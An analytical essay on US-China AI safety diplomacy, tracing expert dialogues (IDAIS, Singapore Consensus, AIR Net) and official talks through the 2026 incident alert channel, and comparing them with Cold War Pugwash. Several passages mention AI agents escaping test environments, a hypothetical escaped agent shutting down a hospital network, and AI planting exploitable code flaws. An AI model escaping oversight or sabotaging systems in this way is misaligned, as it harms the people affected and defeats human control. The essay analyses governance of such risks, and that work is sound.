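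The English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English version defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese version defines them as people who act without a government's authorisation. The Chinese definition excludes a private hacking company working secretly for a state, because the company has authorisation, but the English definition arguably includes it. Governments do use such contractors, so an agreement based on this text would have to settle whether it covers them.

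The estimates of the damage differ too. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Neither version includes a calculation.

### Why the London group wrote about misuse

Earlier statements had also addressed misuse. The Oxford signatories began with it, and the Beijing red lines cover weapons and cyberattacks. The larger change is that loss of control received less attention. It appears in a single sentence near the end of the London statement, as one of the broader risks that the cyber problem should be a warning about. The word "existential", used in both Oxford and Beijing, does not appear in the Venice or London statements.

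Urgency is a good explanation for the new focus. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model that same month because the model could find software flaws, and the signatories noted that frontier systems could now find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. With perhaps a year to prepare, the experts could reasonably spend their three days on hospitals and power grids.

But urgency does not fully explain the choice, because nine months earlier many of the same people had said that existing systems were already undermining their creators' control.

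The subject is also easier for the two governments. Neither wants terrorists to have a new virus or criminals to shut down its banks, and measures against these threats do not require anyone to build AI more slowly. The London text does not discuss attacks by states, although American and Chinese officials regularly accuse each other's countries of hacking. A statement about all AI-enabled cyberattacks would have been more complete but much harder to use in official talks.

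Both explanations are probably right. Urgency explains why the group chose cyberattacks and biology, and the wish for agreement best explains why it limited itself to non-state actors. Each meeting has had its own theme, so the scientists had not necessarily changed their minds about what is most dangerous. Several of the London measures, including national testing bodies and legally binding delays, would also help against loss of control. The next statement will be a better test, because AI systems broke out of their test environments in the summer after the London meeting. If that statement again gives loss of control one sentence, ease of agreement will look like the stronger motive.

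### Research priorities and shared evidence

Some of the same people have also written scientific papers and reports together. In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, whose authors included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi from China, as well as Bengio, Hinton and Russell. They warned that once autonomous AI systems pursue undesirable goals, "we may be unable to keep them in check" (quoted in Common Dreams). They also worried that AI, which already helps write a large share of the world's code, might insert flaws and later exploit them.

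The paper recommends that, until regulation is good enough, companies make "if-then commitments", announcing what safety measures they will take if their models turn out to have particular dangerous abilities. People who disagree about how likely those abilities are can still agree on a response. The weakness is that the company chooses both the trigger and the response, and can change them later. The Venice proposal for early-warning thresholds, made four months later, would give regulators more of that decision.

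The Singapore Consensus of 2025 sets out agreed research priorities, including better ways of measuring risk, thresholds for deciding when to intervene, and tests for dangerous behaviour, such as AI operating outside human control. Xue Lan argued for cooperation on the grounds that rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries" (Euronews, 2025). The comparison works well for accidents that would cross borders, but less well for research that could also give one side an advantage.

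Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the new edition that Xue, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou helped oversee, has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control. It also covers secure testing facilities and ways to verify that a system works as its developers specified. Zhou helped oversee this edition but is not among the signatories of the calls for a ban. His case shows how much easier it is to agree on research than on restraint, because a list of research priorities does not require laboratories to wait for the results.

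The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for the series, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the new edition, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). China was among the countries that nominated or supported experts, according to the China Daily article *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026). The experts had full control over the content, so a nomination does not mean a government agrees with every finding.

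The report sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, ASIS International explains. It describes open-weight models as impossible to recall, with safeguards that are easier to remove. It also finds that Chinese open models were in some cases less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The finding about open-weight risks is unwelcome to Chinese developers, and the finding about the narrower gap is unwelcome to American supporters of a long slowdown.

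The contributors made no policy recommendations. This leaves out the question governments disagree on most, but it gives officials from both countries a source that neither has to regard as the other side's propaganda. Stephen Casper, one of the writers, came close to giving advice at a seminar in Washington, where he said developers have many tools for making closed models safe. For open models, he thought the main obstacles were in managing and governing risk as well as in unsolved technical problems.

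### Zeng Yi's network and the dialogue with Europe

In November 2025, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). It belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations connected with the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment and cooperation abroad. AIR Net's founding text, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), calls on researchers to explore different approaches to AI, warn of ethical risks, advise governments and help the public understand the technology.

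The statement's weakness is that hardly anyone could object to it. It does not mention extinction, loss of control or red lines, and it is much milder than the views of the network's own chairs. Zeng had signed the call for a ban on superintelligence only a month earlier, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had signed the Shanghai statement on deception. The text is probably milder because of the network's host organisation and wide membership.

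AIR Net includes people missing from IDAIS, such as researchers from Brazil and Russia. But 20 of its 30 expert members work at mainland Chinese organisations, and none is listed at an American university or AI company. It may be useful for research between China and countries outside the US-China rivalry, but it can do less about the rivalry itself.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts, held four meetings on military AI with European experts in 2024 and 2025. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the results. In one of the cases the participants worked through, an AI system that advises naval officers mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. The training data may have been poor, the officers may trust the system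 too much, and the countries involved have no standard way to tell each other about the error before somebody retaliates.

The participants agreed that militaries should slow down decisions made with AI at critical moments, so that people have time to think. This would limit how militaries use AI, not how AI is developed. The participants also wanted countries to exchange information about technical flaws and serious incidents, starting with simpler problems such as unreliable systems.

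The experts did not agree on a specific hotline, a list of forbidden uses or a date for any of these measures, and the summary does not discuss superintelligence. They did recommend, among other things, inviting representatives of defence and foreign policy institutions as observers. The experts cannot themselves carry out the military measures they agree on, such as what a navy should do after its software misidentifies a ship.

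## Whether expert work has changed what governments do

Several agreements on AI between the United States and China resemble earlier proposals by experts, but nothing public shows that the governments took the ideas from the experts. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit AI development.

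### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Brookings, an American think tank, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Experts who want to compare ways of testing AI models have little to discuss with diplomats who have come to talk about relations between the two countries.

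The governments' summaries of the day show the same gap. Washington emphasised safe AI and raised concerns about misuse, including by China. Beijing objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words. The understanding included no way to verify compliance, and neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so it required little of either government. It is still the clearest limit on the use of AI that both have endorsed in public.

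### Beijing, May 2026

The governments then held no official AI talks for about two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to People's Daily Online (2026).

Trump told reporters on Air Force One that AI guardrails and Nvidia's H200 chips had both been on the agenda. The Next Web interpreted this as a signal about procedure more than a policy announcement. The chips attracted attention, and Fudan University recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not on the White House's first list of business leaders but boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska.

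The Council on Foreign Relations found that the two governments described parts of the summit differently. China's main summary, for example, left out rare earths, which the White House mentioned. AI and advanced chips also appeared to fall outside the new Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs on less sensitive goods. DigiChina's forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing*, describes the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue.

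By 21 July the American and Chinese governments were planning talks for September on the risks of frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that such talks would teach Washington about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

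### New York and Washington, September 2026

The American position before the talks was unclear. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A week later, he said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and expected to cover both open and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem.

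Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. China's commerce ministry called this the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva, so the meeting was the first only within those consultations. The ministry did not say what the two sides discussed.

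The American account gave more detail. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), Bessent said he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, while Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) notes that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted, and that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks.

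Before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump said he expected no moves toward guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In a social media post quoted in Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. His claim about China was at best partly true, because China opposes a slowdown but Xi called for safeguards at the White House on the day they met.

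*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost matching texts that the two governments published after the summit. Both governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The United States promised another exchange "by November", and China promised it "in November". The American text uses Trump's new name for the technology, "SI", while the Chinese text still uses AI, although the White House had said that both sides would use the new name.

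The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) fairly describes the summit as short on breakthroughs, but the channel put AI safety in an agreed text for the first time since Trump returned to office.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects. The exchange was therefore an American expectation and not yet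 a joint plan.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again. The new restrictions also covered overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reported.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what the minimum was. The same day, according to BigGo Finance, he said he opposed strong rules meant to control or suppress the technology and would not allow them. A weaker guardrail, such as an agreed telephone number, could still be useful, but it would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

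In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump's reported remarks are about bilateral relations and Taiwan. The account does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails" or mention military AI.

A day later Bessent announced the military understanding on American television, in two versions. In the first, people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a person's involvement, so an officer could launch an operation and let drones choose every target. "Involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi agreed on for nuclear weapons, because a person who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved without necessarily being in control.

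*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks describe a separate session of the dialogue promised for November. The presidents' next scheduled meeting was at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel lacks

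The channel is the most practical of these agreements, but the two governments have published only its purpose. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found no public answer to those questions. The governments also had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

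Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in Hangzhou and shuts down a hospital network in Ohio. American officials would see an attack coming from China. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, fears that a government could mistake such a technical failure for an attack. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has published much the same warning about cyber incidents. A quick call from Beijing would help, but a government that had ordered the attack could also claim it was an accident. The Americans would want evidence such as computer logs, but the published texts do not require anyone to supply it.

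Setting the threshold for a warning is also difficult. Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security, which might leave out an agent that escapes from its test environment and does no damage. But a warning would be most useful in that case, because the other country could check whether its own models had the same fault. A lower threshold would bring more warnings, and officials might stop taking them seriously. It would also require each government to admit failures that embarrass its companies or show a rival what their models can do.

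Both governments also depend on companies for information. The failures happen in private laboratories, so an official can pass on only what a company has noticed and reported. For the channel to work, each country would need domestic rules that require developers to report failures quickly.

Kyle Chan of Brookings said cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold it back, according to EconoTimes. Even a good channel would do little about the danger that worries Zeng Yi most, because it comes into use after something has gone wrong. Neither government has agreed to verification, a red line or any limit on training. At the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, scientists wanted warning thresholds to trigger checks before a developer released a model.

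### Xiao Qian's proposal to begin with misuse

On 3 September, 17 days before Bessent announced his proposal, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, published a plan for the talks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) sorts the agenda into the three kinds of risk used in the International AI Safety Report.

She would begin with misuse by criminals, terrorists and other groups outside government. The two countries could list the kinds of infrastructure that deserve special protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI. They could also make their watermarks for AI content compatible and cooperate against fraud.

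The second kind is malfunctions. For these, Xiao wants the governments to compare their methods for testing models before release, reporting incidents and classifying risks, with a joint technical group that meets regularly. The third kind is wider effects on society, such as on children, jobs and education.

Xiao calls misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, but she also says that effects on society may be the least sensitive subject and the easiest place to show goodwill. It is not obvious why misuse should come first, unless it is more urgent. Like the advice in *Qiushi* to start with easier subjects, her order has the weakness of leaving loss of control, a type of malfunction, until later.

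Her modest but useful suggestion for emergencies is to start with named contact points in the relevant agencies and let them grow into a fuller crisis system, because neither government has enough expertise of its own yet. The occasions she lists for contact include unexpected behaviour by a frontier model and the discovery of a vulnerability, a broader set than incidents that could affect national security.

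Xiao criticises both governments. She says Washington asks to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and that Beijing lets the Americans shape the talks by not publishing a clear agenda. Her criticism of Beijing soon looked right, when the only detailed proposal in New York came from Bessent. Xiao also advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions right before a dialogue, but the United States ignored this in November.

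### The Sanders meeting

Four scholars made a public case for cooperation in Washington in late April, two weeks before Trump went to Beijing. Senator Bernie Sanders brought together Xue Lan and Zeng Yi from China with Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. The scholars agreed that AI could plausibly become uncontrollable and that current assessments may underestimate the risk, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

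Xue made the most specific proposal, for "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers would develop safety technology together, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks jointly. This goes well beyond the channel that the governments agreed on five months later. Joint monitoring would let both countries see a problem as it developed, rather than leaving one to decide when to tell the other, as the channel does.

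The meeting did influence one politician, Sanders, who cited the scholars in May when he called for a treaty. But he opposes Trump, who negotiates with China, and nothing suggests that the meeting influenced Trump or Bessent. The decision to open talks in May came soon after the meeting, but this is weak evidence of influence because planning for a summit starts long before the final two weeks.

### Looking for a path from experts to officials

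An expert proposal can resemble a later agreement by coincidence, so similarity alone does not show that the experts influenced the agreement. In the table, a link is "documented" if a politician or official credits the experts or a record shows their work in use. It is "plausible" if experts had worked on the same idea earlier and had some access to officials. It is "unsupported" if only the timing or general subject fits.

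| Political step | Closest expert work | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Unofficial talks on AI and national security between Brookings and CISS, from 2019 | Plausible |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Zeng Yi's speech to the Security Council, July 2023 | Plausible |
| Sanders's call for a treaty, May 2026 | His meeting with the four scholars | Documented |
| Trump and Xi's agreement to start talks, May 2026 | The Sanders meeting and the IDAIS London statement, both in April | Unsupported |
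| Channel for incidents, September 2026 | IDAIS in Venice, 2024; Xiao's contact points | Plausible |
| Exchange of testing methods, expected by Bessent in November 2026 | IDAIS in London; Xiao's technical group | Plausible |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | None identifiable, since nobody defined them | Unsupported |
| Human involvement in military AI, November 2026 | Talks on military AI between CISS and European experts | Plausible |

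The only documented link between expert work and government is to a senator. No IDAIS scientist is known to have been part of an official delegation, and none of the officials quoted on the 2026 agreements credits a scientist or a dialogue.

Some of the plausible links are weaker than others. Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that people must make the final decision on nuclear weapons, but the United States had already committed to this in 2022 and did not need to learn it from him. He and other Chinese experts may still have made it easier for Beijing to agree. Similarly, a Pentagon directive had required human judgement over the use of force since 2012, which makes it harder to show that the Shenzhen understanding originated with experts.

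The incident channel is the strongest case for expert influence. Scientists in Venice had wanted national authorities that could detect AI incidents and respond together, and the contact points in Xiao's article closely resemble what the presidents announced 22 days later. But the American side proposed the channel, and the experts with the best access to officials, such as Xue, who advises the State Council, had that access in Beijing. Their most likely contribution was helping the Chinese government decide to accept the proposal. No public record shows who advised the government in the days between Bessent's proposal and the announcement.

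On the American side, company executives had better access to the government than researchers did. Curi and Caputo report that Bessent stood beside Trump at a press conference during the June G7 meeting, where heads of AI companies discussed common standards with the administration. He had also helped repair Anthropic's relations with the White House. Before the New York talks, the executives were calling for coordination with China on safety standards. If anyone outside government suggested an alert system to Bessent, it was more likely one of them than a professor at an IDAIS meeting.

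The experts' more distinctive proposals are registration of advanced models, red lines for self-copying, safety cases, and verification. None of these appears in the texts or official accounts of the American and Chinese agreements. If the scientists had strongly influenced the negotiators, at least one of them probably would. These omissions are stronger evidence than what the agreements include, because governments have used hotlines since the Cold War and could easily have thought of another one, and almost anyone can support "human control".

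Xiao attributes this mainly to political obstacles, and writes that IDAIS and other unofficial dialogues are already discussing many of the technical questions. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have the knowledge while governments have the power to decide. On her account, experts have prepared material that officials have not yet chosen to use.

That description is reasonable, although Xiao has a stake in it because her centre runs such dialogues. It is also hard to disprove. Participants in Track II dialogues usually promise confidentiality, and negotiators gain little by admitting that an idea came from a foreign professor, so the lack of documented links is fairly weak evidence that there was no influence.

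### Other explanations

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control probably did more than any joint statement to make an alert system seem necessary. But no official has publicly cited them as a reason for the channel, so this explanation is plausible but undocumented, as are most explanations that credit the experts.

Trade bargaining explains the setting of the September dialogue well. The dialogue took place inside the trade consultations, with the Treasury secretary and a vice premier in charge, and the governments wanted results to announce at each summit. Quick results are hard to get on AI. Ng reports that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought farm trade easier to advance than contentious issues such as AI and chip controls. But an alert channel is easy to set up and commits neither government to much, so they could agree on it without settling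 those issues. Trade bargaining explains the content less well, because the negotiators kept chip controls, the most obvious thing to exchange for AI safety measures, out of the New York talks.

Public alarm probably explains part of the timing. Amodei published his pacing proposal on 12 September, other executives supported him, and Bessent announced the alert system eight days later. The governments had been planning talks on the risks of frontier models since at least July, so the executives' appeals did not cause the meeting, though they may have affected what Bessent proposed.

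Chinese commentators had another theory, that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Asia Times reports that they pointed in particular to the partnerships China formed with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference on 17 July. Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks two months earlier, so those partnerships cannot explain the original decision.

These causes can also work together. An accident can persuade officials that they need a plan quickly, and they may then pick up one that experts wrote years before. The experts would then have influenced the content of an agreement without causing it. The evidence for this influence would be much stronger if the governments next adopted a definition of a reportable incident in terms taken from an IDAIS statement or from Xiao's list.

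### How nuclear scientists reached their governments

The scholars at the Sanders meeting compared their task with nuclear arms control during the Cold War. In that case, one can trace a proposal from scientists to a head of government.

Western and Soviet scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. One problem they discussed was how to detect underground nuclear tests, which are easier to hide than explosions in the air. Washington wanted inspectors to visit Soviet territory, and Moscow suspected they would be spies. In September 1962 a group of American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed, automatic earthquake detectors, called "black boxes", that would reduce the need for visits. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy and offered to accept automatic stations.

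No comparable evidence exists for AI. The scientists had proposed a specific device for one dispute, and within months a leader offered it to his rival. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections. Their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could already detect cheating from a distance, but not underground.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits, most of which suggest that restraint will be harder to achieve for AI. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run may look from outside like any other work in a data centre. Governments owned the bombs, but companies own most of the leading AI models and can profit from continuing to develop them. Some of the Soviet scientists had also worked on their country's weapons, which gave them an authority with its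 leaders that few IDAIS members have.

The AI experts may look less influential than they are because the official AI talks of 2026 are only months old and their records are closed. By contrast, historians have been able to study the Soviet side partly because archives opened and participants published memoirs after the Cold War.
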